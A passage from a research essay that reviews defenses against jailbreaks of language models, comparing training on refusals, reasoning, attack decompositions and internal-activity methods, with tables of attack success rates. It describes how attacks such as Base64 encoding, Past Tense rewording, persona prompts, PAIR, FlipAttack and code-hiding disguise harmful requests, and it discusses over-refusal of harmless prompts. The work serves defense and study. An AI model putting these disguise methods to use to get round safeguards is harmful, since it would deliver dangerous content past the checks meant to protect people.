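| Reasoned | The user's intent, the category of harm and the reason, then the refusal |
| Decomposed | The moves and the hidden request, then the refusal |
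| Mismatched | The decomposition of a different message, then the refusal |

The third condition uses the training data format from *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*. Each condition would also include a similar-looking harmless message with a helpful answer, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing every story. Chen and colleagues' results show that the examples must stay in the same position. Wang, Yang and colleagues' results show that the system prompt must also stay the same and that the experiment should be repeated with a second system prompt.

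The researchers would then try attacks at all five steps, along with harmless requests and a control with no examples. Assuming independent attempts and the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, they would need about 200 attempts per condition at each step to detect a fall in attack success rate from 20% to 10%, and about 900 to detect a fall to 15%.

They could run everything twice more, once telling the model to look for the tactics from the examples and once telling it to write a decomposition of the new message before answering. The first run would test Prediction 2 if the control without examples got a similar warning. The second would test whether an explanation helps only when the model writes its own.

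If demonstrations merely remind the model to be careful, the bare and decomposed conditions should do about equally well at every step. If they teach the model to recognize manipulation, the decomposed condition should do better at steps two and three, where the new attack uses moves identified in the examples, and lose most of that advantage at step four. The mismatched condition tests whether the analyses need to be accurate. If it does as well as the decomposed condition, the benefit would come from having some analysis in the prompt, right or wrong, and the developer would not need accurate ones.

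## What refusal training leaves unlearned

A model trained only on bare refusals has seen neither examples of manipulation nor reasons for refusing. When it fails on a disguised request, it may lack the knowledge it needs, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. A defense that teaches by explanation can build on much more existing knowledge in the second case.

### Mismatched generalization

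In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization, in which the model has many abilities that safety training doesn't cover, because pretraining uses a far larger and more varied body of text. A prompt that relies on one of these abilities may get a competent answer instead of a refusal.

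Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read it, and gave harmful answers to 34% of 32 harmful requests sent that way. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the messages. Because the more capable model was less safe on this test, they argued that making models larger would not solve the problem unless safety training grew as broad as the models' abilities.

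Training a model against one kind of attack did not protect it from others either. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and a role-play prompt that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests never worked on Claude. Claude even refused a harmless request presented the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against it.

These models are long obsolete, and the explanation was always incomplete. It explains why a model doesn't refuse a prompt outside its safety training, but not whether the model could have recognized the harm.

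### Results after training on refusals

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, which introduced a method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. They took two Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned both on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote the responses.

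They then tried plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. One kind was popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. Self Cipher presents the conversation as being in code, Past Tense turns a request into a question about history, and the persuasive attacks typically build a fictional or simulated scenario around the request. The training data contained no jailbreaks, so all four belong to step four, a new move. The table shows the attack success rates, and its last two columns cover models that learned to reason before answering, by a method explained below.

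| Test | Prompts | Refusals, 8B | Refusals, 8B, best of 64 | Refusals, 70B | Reasoning, 8B | Reasoning, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 200 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Popular jailbreaks | 200 | 45.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher | 200 | 58.0% | 16.5% | 94.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past Tense | 100 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasive attacks | 50 | 92.0% | 32.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 38.0% |

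Refusal training worked well on plain requests and badly on everything else. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on two of the four jailbreaks, as mismatched generalization would predict.

Training on more refusals did not reliably help. The popular jailbreaks succeeded against the 8B model 31.5% of the time when it was trained on only 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary instructions, and 45.5% of the time when it was trained on the full set. But the success rate of the Past Tense attack fell from 66% to 50% with the larger set. The full set also had more ordinary instructions, and the extra helpful answers may have canceled some of the benefit of the extra refusals.

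### Testing the inference from 64 answers

The best-of-64 results are the main evidence that the models had safety knowledge they were not using. Wang, Qin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each attack and counted the attack as successful only if all of them were harmful. With this measure, the success rate fell from 92% to 32% for persuasive attacks and from 45.5% to 5% for popular jailbreaks. The researchers concluded that the model "possesses sufficient safety-related latent knowledge" but that refusal training doesn't draw it out consistently.

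Choosing the safest of many answers favors any model that sometimes refuses, for whatever reason. If s is the chance that one answer to a given prompt is safe, and the samples are independent, then:

best-of-N ASR = average of (1 − s)ᴺ over all prompts

A model that answers each attack safely only 5% of the time has an ordinary attack success rate of 95% but a best-of-64 rate of under 4%.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to a common measure of mathematical ability, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Given 8,192 tries at each problem, one model solved every problem in a probability test whose correct answers took only 30 different values. A safety judge gives only two verdicts, so a lucky success is even more likely. Dragoi and colleagues would instead count the problems a model solves in at least a fixed share of its attempts.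 For jailbreaks, that could be the share of attacks the model resists in at least 80% of its answers.

The published figures allow a check on whether luck alone explains the safe answers. With eight samples per prompt, the persuasive attacks succeeded 64% of the time. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe answer, that chance would be about 5.4% per sample, and the attacks would succeed only about 3% of the time with 64 samples. They actually succeeded 32% of the time, so 16 of the 50 prompts got no safe answer in 64 tries, while others must have got them fairly often. The model was therefore responding to something in the prompts, although it could have been the wording of a particular disguise rather than the harm behind it.

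Another problem is that the two measurements used different temperatures. The single answer was generated at a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, and the 64 samples at a temperature of 1, where the choice is more random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small models 876 plain harmful requests and repeated each one five times at each temperature setting. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that got differing verdicts rose from 5.1% at a temperature of zero to 23.6% at 1. Across all four models, compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, which Larsen suggests may be because the answers were less coherent. A judge would probably mark a garbled answer as safe, so some of the apparent knowledge may come from incoherent answers.

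A better test would put harmless requests in the same disguises and sample 64 answers to each. A model that refused 5% of all messages at random would refuse about 96% of requests at least once, whether harmful or harmless. If refusals were much more common for harmful requests, the model would have to be detecting the harm. Wang, Qin and colleagues report no such comparison.

Even a good result would be weak evidence of what training could achieve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that success over repeated samples neither predicts nor bounds performance after further training. In practice, the attacker also chooses which response to use. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, best-of-64 scoring counts it as safe, but an attacker with 64 tries will almost certainly get a harmful answer.

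### Signs of harm inside the model

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge in the model's internal activity. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found two directions by comparing the model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests. Activity along the first direction, at the end of the user's message, indicates whether the model treats the request as harmful. Activity along the second, a few tokens later, indicates whether the model is about to refuse.

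Three attacks affected the model's harm and refusal signals differently. A prompt that gave the model a persona left the harm signal strong but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR, which uses a model to disguise prompts, suppressed the harm signal. An attack that hid the request in computer code suppressed both. Once the model began to answer, the harm signal came back strongly under the persona and PAIR attacks but only weakly under the code attack. This suggests that the model has plenty of unused knowledge about the persona attack but much less about the code attack.

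The post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describes a detector that reads the harm signal inside Qwen2. The detector caught 75% of persuasive prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. This supports the idea that models have knowledge they don't use, and it does so for the kind of attack on which refusal training did worst. But Qwen2 had already had its developer's safety training, unlike the models that Wang, Qin and colleagues started from.

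A signal can separate harmful from harmless prompts without representing harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but one for Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% and 42% on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. The researchers then made harmful requests harmless without changing their phrasing, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". A Llama probe still labeled nearly 80% of the new requests malicious. When the researchers reworded the same harmless requests, the probe classified 96% of them correctly, so it had mostly learned how malicious requests are usually phrased.

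Chua and colleagues built their harm direction from a standard set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary chats, which also differ in phrasing, so their direction may track phrasing rather than harm too. The post on Qwen2 provides some evidence against this, because its researchers altered the model's activity as well as reading it. When they pushed the activity on a harmless request along the harm direction and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, its answer changed from no to yes. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no. A harm direction that tracked only phrasing would be unlikely to change the answer.

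### Probes on unseen attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They collected 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods on five models. Probes trained on all 35 methods were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

The researchers then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time. The probes' average accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70%, and individual results were often below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Only the probes for a Mistral model with little safety training did consistently better. In an earlier version of the study, which used a single model, a simple linear probe was 93% accurate on methods included in its training but averaged 64% on omitted ones.

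An accuracy below 50% means that a feature associated with success in the known attacks was associated with failure in the new one. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt. This fits Prediction 1 and the part of Prediction 4 about new moves.

The probe results don't rule out learning the broader lesson of looking for the hidden request. The probes could not learn it, because nearly every prompt in the collection hid a harmful request and the probes had to predict only which prompts would work.

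### Training on guided reasoning

Safety Reasoning with Guidelines tries to make the model use what it has by having it reason before it answers. It has three stages:

1. GPT-4o receives each harmful request with a set of guidelines in front of it. They tell it to consider the request from several angles, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning between 0 and 1, and check that score before answering.
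2. One model checks whether the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another checks whether the answer was a refusal. The researchers keep only the responses that pass both checks.
3. The researchers remove the guidelines from the prompt and fine-tune the model to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone. This is called context distillation, and it puts the effect of the instructions into the weights. The user sees only the final answer.

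None of the guidelines describes a manipulation. Even so, the four jailbreaks succeeded less often than they did after training on bare refusals, with the average success rate falling from 61% to 16% in the 8B model and from 69% to 15% in the 70B model. If plain requests are the near case and refusal training is the starting point, the 8B model's transfer ratio is 0.74. The models also did slightly better on average at coding, mathematics and using tools. Wang, Qin and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless prompts.

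Persuasive attacks still succeeded against the 8B model 44% of the time (95% interval roughly 31% to 58%, based on 50 prompts). With the smaller training set, they succeeded 72% of the time, not much better than the 84% for bare refusals. Wang, Qin and colleagues suggest that resisting these attacks requires recognizing the user's intent, which their guidelines never mentioned.

In an experiment with the smaller training set, reasoning in steps without reflection or scores barely reduced the success rate of popular jailbreaks, which was 30% compared with 31.5% after training on bare refusals. Adding reflection and a safety score lowered the rate to 11%, and adding the final check lowered it to 4.5%. Without that check, the model could give its own reasoning the lowest possible safety score and still produce the harmful answer.

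This is good evidence for the part of Prediction 5 that requires the learner to use the explanation in the answer, but the Self Cipher results show that it doesn't hold for every attack. Reasoning in steps alone cut Self Cipher's success rate from 50% to 2.5%, which left little for the later additions to improve.

### A guideline added at test time

PAIR was harder still to defend against. For each of 50 harmful requests, an attacking model had up to 60 attempts, and the defense succeeded only if the target resisted all of them. Wang, Qin and colleagues read the successful attacks and found that most used an imaginary role or scenario. They then added one sentence before each request, telling the model to keep safety and ethics in mind even in virtual situations.

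| Model and training | PAIR success rate | With the added guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, refusals | 96% | 96% |
| 70B, refusals | 94% | 84% |
| 8B, reasoning | 68% | 14% |
| 70B, reasoning | 58% | 4% |

This comes close to testing Prediction 2. A one-sentence cue at test time fixed most of the failures in models that had learned to reason about safety, but did little for models that had not. Likewise, in the tumor experiments, the hint helped only the students who had read the relevant story. A general increase in caution can't easily explain the difference between the models, because the cue should have made the refusal-trained models more cautious too.

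The models may also have differed in how well they could use the guideline. A refusal-trained model starts its answer immediately, so the guideline has to change the first few words. A reasoning model can apply the guideline to the request, lower its safety score, and then answer. If so, the result shows the benefit of reasoning about the guideline before answering as much as it shows hidden knowledge.

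David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found something similar with probes. They added a short instruction after the user's message and read the probe at the end of the instruction, using test datasets left out of the probe's training. They measured AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction to classify the message raised AUC by almost four percentage points, even when the labels were just "A" and "B". A reminder to read the message carefully didn't help. The benefit came from asking for a verdict, which the models trained with guidelines already reach before they answer.

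The added guideline is weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests. The researchers wrote it after seeing which attacks had succeeded, so it was aimed at the weakness they were about to measure. A fair test would fix the guideline's wording before trying a new attack. The guideline also gave the models new information by warning about imaginary situations, which their guidelines had never mentioned, whereas a cue in Prediction 2 only points to a lesson the model has already learned. Wang, Qin and colleagues also do not report how the guideline affected harmless requests for fiction, where it would be most likely to do damage.

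### Changing internal activity directly

Two other methods did much better on persuasive attacks without teaching any reasoning. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers, uses training to change the internal activity that harmful content produces in a model, which disrupts the harmful answer. Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activity to encourage harmful answers and trains the model to respond safely anyway.

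Wang, Qin and colleagues compared their own method, training with guidelines, with published versions of rerouting and latent adversarial training. All three started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had its developer's safety training. Persuasive attacks succeeded 32% of the time against the original model, 26% after training with guidelines, 4% after rerouting and 2% after latent adversarial training. The drop from 32% to 26% is only three prompts out of 50, which could easily be chance. The other two methods' lead over training with guidelines is too large to be chance, but differences in training data may explain part of it.

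A model therefore doesn't need to produce an explanation to resist a new kind of manipulation. This doesn't contradict Prediction 5, which compares explained examples with unexplained ones. But it means that better transfer after training on explanations would not, by itself, show that explanations are the best way to improve transfer.

Chua and colleagues compared three methods on two chat models: fine-tuning on refusals, circuit breakers, and their own method, HARC. HARC trains the model's harm and refusal signals to rise together on harmful requests, both while the model reads the prompt and while it answers. The table gives attack success rates and the share of harmless prompts refused on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

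| Model and added training | Persuasive attacks | Code attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 65.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals | 3.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, circuit breakers | 3.5% | 27.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 72.8% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, refusals | 27.5% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
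| Qwen 2.5 7B, circuit breakers | 48.3% | 39.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HARC | 4.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Circuit breakers worked far better on Llama than on Qwen, so their success against persuasion in the earlier comparison may not carry over to other models. More surprisingly, training on bare refusals nearly stopped persuasive attacks on Llama, whereas in the study by Wang, Qin and colleagues the attacks still succeeded 92% of the time after such training. The two studies used different prompts and judges, and they also had different starting points. Chua and colleagues used a model that already had some safety training, which more refusals may have strengthened. Training on refusals also made the model refuse more than twice as many harmless prompts.

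Almost nothing worked against the code attack. HARC had little harm signal to connect to a refusal, because the models processed these prompts almost as if they were harmless. Training on bare refusals raised the attack's success rate by about ten percentage points in both models.

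## Training on attacks taken apart into their moves

An example that breaks an attack into its moves might help a model with requests hidden in computer code, by showing it how the prompt hides the request and how to find it. Pu and colleagues included an attack that hides requests in code in the training data for Cognitive-Driven Defense. Cognitive-Driven Defense appears to be the closest anyone has come to training a model on worked examples of manipulation.

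### From a list of moves to a training set

The researchers derived their twenty-one moves from thirteen jailbreak techniques, drawing on a theory of how people deceive one another in conversation. The moves range from swapping single words to nesting one scenario inside another. A language model writes each training example. It receives a prompt and the list of moves, then produces a response and the reasoning behind it, including how each move conceals the harm. A second model scores each example for correct and consistent reasoning, and people check a sample and fix the faulty ones. The data also include harmless prompts.

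Supervised fine-tuning used at most 1,904 examples, with disguises from eight of the thirteen techniques. It minimizes this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(reasoning, response | prompt, moves)

This is the loss from refusal training with a longer target. The probability in it is the probability of the reasoning given the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the response given the prompt and the reasoning. The model therefore learns to refuse after writing an analysis, as Prediction 5 requires. The formula also conditions on the list of moves, but Pu and colleagues don't say whether the model still sees that list when they test it. If it does, part of the benefit may come from being reminded of the moves.

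### A reward for naming new moves

After the supervised stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to find moves that were not on the list. The model writes eight outputs for each prompt. An output earns one point for a correct answer and another for sound reasoning, which means that each move it names corresponds to something in the prompt and that the analysis contains nothing harmful. The algorithm then compares each output with the others in its group:

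r = (points − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Up to here, this is a standard method called GRPO. Pu and colleagues add a bonus for every move that another language model judges to be new:

bonus = min(α × H, |r| ÷ κ)

total reward = r + the sum of the bonuses

H is the average entropy of the tokens that name the move. It is zero if the model was certain of every token and higher if several alternatives were about equally likely, so the bonus is larger when the model was unsure of the name. The constant α sets the size of the bonus, and κ, which is greater than 1, keeps any single bonus smaller than the ordinary reward.

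The formula can also give the bonus to incorrect outputs. Suppose six of the eight outputs are correct and earn two points each, and the other two are incorrect and earn none. Then r is 0.58 for the correct outputs and −1.73 for the incorrect ones. If κ is 2, each new move can add up to 0.87 to an incorrect output but only 0.29 to a correct one. An incorrect output that names three new moves could therefore score 0.87, higher than the 0.58 of a correct output that names none. Judging from the results, this seems to have done little damage in practice, perhaps because few outputs named that many new moves.

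### Results on seen and unseen attacks

Pu and colleagues ran seven attacks on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and had GPT-4o judge the answers. An attack succeeded only if the answer received the highest score on a five-level harm scale, so an answer with some prohibited content could still count as a failed attack. They class four of the attacks as unseen because these appeared in 2025 and, in their view, use moves missing from the list. They class the other three as seen.

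The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B at each stage of training. The transfer ratios compare the average for the two seen attacks in the table with the average for the four unseen ones.

| Stage of training | ReNeLLM (seen) | CodeAttack (seen) | Four unseen attacks, average | Transfer ratio | Unseen ASR ÷ seen ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 78.7% | 91.7% | – | 1.1 |
| Supervised | 3.2% | 4.6% | 24.6% | 0.77 | 6.3 |
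| Supervised, then ordinary GRPO | 1.9% | 1.4% | 14.9% | 0.85 | 9.0 |
| Full method, with the bonus | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 0.97 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from the study's main results because the full-method row in the published comparison of training stages presumably contains a copying mistake. It matches the main results for Llama 3.1 8B, rather than Qwen, to the second decimal place. The mistake makes little difference here, since the Llama figures give an unseen average of 2.8% and the same transfer ratio.

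Supervised training on decompositions largely carried over to the unseen attacks, but those attacks still succeeded about six times as often as the seen ones. The newer attacks might just be harder to stop. Two other defenses in the study involve no training, so they help test this. Rewording the prompt has a transfer ratio of 0.94, and reminding the model to behave responsibly has one of 0.96. The difficulty of the newer attacks therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop to 0.77 with supervised training.

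The gain from ordinary GRPO is hard to interpret, because the researchers reserved some of the thirteen techniques for this stage. The model may have improved because it was trained on new attacks, whatever the learning method. The gain from the bonus is easier to interpret. If both versions of reinforcement learning used the same prompts, the bonus cut the unseen average from 14.9% to 4.2%, a difference too large to be chance. But Pu and colleagues don't report which new moves the model named or how often, so the bonus may have helped just by making the model's reasoning more varied.

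### Whether the unseen moves were new

Prediction 4 is that naming the moves helps with new combinations of known moves but much less with new moves. A fall from 92% to 25% after supervised training looks like strong evidence against the claim about new moves, if the unseen attacks used new moves.

That is doubtful. One of the attacks, FlipAttack, reverses text, and the list includes "Reversal". SeqAR uses a series of invented characters, and the list includes fictional scenarios. QueryAttack puts the request into a structured query language, and the list includes alternative formats such as code. By the five steps of distance, these attacks may be variants or new combinations of known moves. If so, the study is better evidence for the hopeful half of Prediction 4 than against the pessimistic half.

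A model can evidently learn the name of a move and still miss an attack that uses it, as the results for FlipAttack show. It was the most successful of the unseen attacks at every stage, with a success rate of 33% after supervised training, 22% after ordinary GRPO and 6% after the full method. Pu and colleagues point to another part of FlipAttack, the noise it adds to the prompt, which is unlike the structural changes in the attacks they trained on.

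They noticed this in a further experiment, in which they trained the model on moves from two or three of five attacks, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. Training on moves from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected the model well against the remaining attacks, and better than training on moves from PAIR and FlipAttack. The researchers observe that ReNeLLM and CodeAttack nest scenarios and map content onto other forms, much as the function-calling attack does. They conclude that transfer may depend on a deeper similarity than the surface form of the moves, which agrees with structure-mapping theory and Prediction 1.

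However, they proposed the explanation after seeing the results and did not measure the likeness. The test attacks also differed depending on which attacks a model was trained on. For a model trained on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, they included PAIR, which succeeded only 30% of the time before training, and the average success rate was 71%. For a model trained on PAIR and FlipAttack, all three test attacks started near 80% or above, and the average was 87%. These differences could explain some of the apparent difference in transfer. A better test would rate the likeness of each pair of attacks in advance and compare how far each attack's success rate fell.

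### What the study can't show

Pu and colleagues did not train any model on the same disguised prompts with bare refusals in place of the decompositions, so their results can't show that the decompositions caused the improvement. The model might have learned as much from 1,904 varied examples with the right response.

The near-zero rates on seen attacks are especially weak evidence that decompositions help, because training without any explanation can also produce them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a model so that a disguise changes its internal activity as little as possible. On new requests in fixed attack templates, this training cut the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to zero.

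The rival defenses in Pu and colleagues' study raise similar doubts about the results on unseen attacks. SafeDecoding, which changes how the model chooses its tokens without explaining anything, held the attacks' average success rate to 9.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. That is lower than decompositions achieved with supervised training alone or with ordinary GRPO added. R2D, which trains a model to reason about safety without the list of moves, let 29% of them succeed, not much more than the 25% after supervised training on decompositions. R2D's transfer ratio is also 0.77. If R2D had not also trained on the older attacks, the newer ones may be especially hard for defenses that rely on reasoning. These methods differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but their results give no reason to credit the decompositions with most of the benefit.

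### The same disguises with and without reasons

*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* includes something close to the missing control for its method, Safety Chain-of-Thought. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 4,994 short harmful requests in slang or uncommon dialects, or with persuasive context such as role play and expert endorsement. Each training answer to a harmful request analyzes the intent and the harm before refusing, and harmless requests get the same kind of analysis followed by a helpful answer.

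The researchers then removed one part of the training data at a time. They trained one version of the model on the disguised requests with refusals but no reasoning, and another with reasoning but no disguises. The table shows their average results for each of three groups of attacks. Six attacks resemble the training disguises, five translate the request into another language, and six add distracting tasks or rules about the answer's form.

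| Model and attacks | Before | Disguises only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, like training | 27.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B, translation | 37.0% | 7.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B, form and distraction | 66.5% | 6.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, like training | 7.2% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 22.8% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, form and distraction | 7.0% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

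Mistral did about equally well with and without the reasoning on attacks like the training disguises. On translated requests, which the training disguises did not include, the reasoning cut the attack success rate from 7.4% to 1.0% in Mistral and from 14.2% to 2.0% in Llama. The dart-throwing experiment with children showed the same pattern. With translation as the far case, the reasoning raised the transfer ratio from 0.83 to 1.00 in Mistral and from 0.54 to 0.91 in Llama.

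This is the best support so far for the claim in Prediction 5 that examples with explanations work better than examples without them. But the reasoning never names a manipulation, so the study shows that explaining the aim of a prompt helps, without testing whether it also helps to explain how that aim is hidden.

Leaving out the disguises changed the researchers' figures for rules about the answer's form by half a percentage point or less, although they write that it notably weakened the defense. Disguises seem to have helped more against GCG, an attack that optimizes a string of characters. GCG succeeded against Mistral 88% of the time with disguises only, 50% with reasoning only and 38% with both.

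The researchers also got much of the benefit without any training, by adding instructions to the prompt that told the original models to assess the request first. With the wording that worked best for Mistral, out of three, translated requests succeeded 1.8% of the time on Mistral and 6.4% on Llama. Both rates were lower than those after training on disguised requests without reasoning. Apparently, the models could already recognize most of the translated requests as harmful but needed something to make them check. This fits Prediction 2, although the instruction called for a general habit rather than a lesson from particular examples.

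### Rules, cases and rewards for reasoning

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and o3 to reason about its safety policy. The method starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and puts the policy into its weights by context distillation, as in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that is given the policy. In one example, o1 decodes an encoded request, writes that the user "is effectively tricking me", checks the policy and refuses.

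OpenAI says that the training generalizes strongly to unfamiliar safety cases. Its published summary compares o1 with GPT-4o and models from other companies. These models differ from o1 in far more than their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning about rules. The jailbreaks may also have been unusually easy for o1 to resist because, as thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment*, people had essentially designed them to work on models that don't reason this way.

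Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on smaller models in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They fine-tuned three versions of each model on 500 harmful requests, one with bare refusals, one with reasoning from detailed rules, and one with reasoning from a simple rule and illustrative cases. The cases are a kind of worked example, since they show how to judge particular requests. A fourth version, CADA, used reinforcement learning with the cases. None of the training requests was a jailbreak, so both attacks in the table are at step four. The persuasive attack misrepresents the purpose of the request.

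| Model and attack | Before | Bare refusals | Reasoning from rules | Reasoning from cases | CADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 44.4% | 37.1% | 38.0% | 30.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, persuasion | 19.4% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Deepthought 8B, PAIR | 84.0% | 51.4% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 76.2% |
| Deepthought 8B, persuasion | 48.7% | 6.1% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 23.0% |

Reasoning from cases worked better than reasoning from rules in every row, though the difference for PAIR on Deepthought is small enough to be chance. But bare refusals beat rules every time and cases three times out of four. On Deepthought they also beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin. Taken alone, these attack success rates contradict Prediction 5.

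This is probably because the models trained on bare refusals had become more cautious in general, as they also refused many more harmless requests. Safety Chain-of-Thought balanced its refusals with thousands of helpful answers, and in that study the models trained without reasoning did worse on unfamiliar attacks. The benefit of explanations may therefore be visible only when the training also penalizes refusing everything.

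Jin and colleagues also found that reasoning can make a model less safe. When they told the original Llama 3 8B, with no further training, to reason from the detailed rules before answering, PAIR's success rate rose from 44% to 78% and the persuasive attack's rose from 19% to 62%. The same instruction helped Deepthought, which already had practice in reasoning. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of rules draws the model's attention to the listed harms and away from others. The result is hard to reconcile with the Safety Chain-of-Thought study, where instructions worked without training, but the two studies used different wording, attacks and versions of Llama.

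Reasoning models are not automatically safer either. In the benchmark *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), attacks succeeded 50% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 31% against Llama 3.1. Some of the attacks led the model to write steps that justified the harmful request. The two models are very different, but the comparison shows why Prediction 5 requires a correct explanation and not just any reasoning.

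The reward in CADA doesn't depend on the quality of the model's reasoning. A harmful answer scores −1, a refusal without reasoning scores 0, and a refusal with any reasoning scores 1. The researchers dropped a check on the content of the reasoning because they found that the reasons for correct refusals were generally sound. Practice at reasoning and then refusing was therefore enough to lower attack success rates after reinforcement learning on Llama, without a reward for better explanations.

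Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reward the reasoning much more directly:

reward = safety reasoning + α₁ × harmlessness + α₂ × consistency + α₃ × usefulness

Another language model grades each part. For the first, it checks whether the model being trained explicitly assessed the request, and for the third, whether the answer agrees with that assessment. This third part, the consistency term, closely matches the requirement in Prediction 5 that the learner use the explanation. Sun and colleagues report better safety than rival methods on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. However, their training prompts include adversarial ones, so good results on jailbreaks are weaker evidence that the models can handle new moves than they would be after training on plain requests alone.

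The other condition in Prediction 5, that the explanation be right, remains untested because no study here deliberately trained a model on wrong explanations. Retraining on Pu and colleagues' data with decompositions matched to the wrong attacks would test it.

### Learning from harmless trick questions

WildJailbreak, which contains thousands of tactics, has been a hard test for models trained on reasons alone. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), researchers trained models to reason about plain harmful requests. The models then resisted several unfamiliar attacks well but did worse on WildJailbreak, as Nguyen and colleagues' models had. Training on all of a larger reasoning dataset gave a similar result. The researchers concluded that the training needed adversarial prompts.

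In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried tricky prompts that mostly have nothing to do with safety. One is a question about whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 meters away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, and overlook that the car has to be there. The researchers collected 72,000 such questions from posts on a Chinese forum and wrote a note for each, identifying the trap and its correction. These notes are much like attack decompositions, but for harmless questions.

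The model being trained answers each question without the note. A frozen copy of the same model is given the note and calculates how probable each next token in that answer should be. Training moves the trained model's probabilities toward the copy's. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak after this training, after ordinary safety fine-tuning on 5,000 examples without jailbreaks, and after both. The judge counted unsafe and controversial answers as successful attacks.

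| Model | Before | Trick questions | Safety examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

In all three models, the trick questions reduced the success rate more than the safety examples did, but the safety examples worked better on another set of jailbreaks, Strata-Sword. Training on the trick questions before safety fine-tuning improved the results in all nine combinations of model and test set, by an average of 12 percentage points.

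This transfer is farther than in any of the other training studies, since almost none of the questions hid a harmful request. It also suggests that Prediction 4 is too pessimistic, because a general habit of looking past the surface of a question seems to help with moves that no example named. But the researchers ran each training setup only once and had no control trained the same way on 72,000 ordinary questions. They also did not test the method without the roughly 1% of questions that concerned safety.

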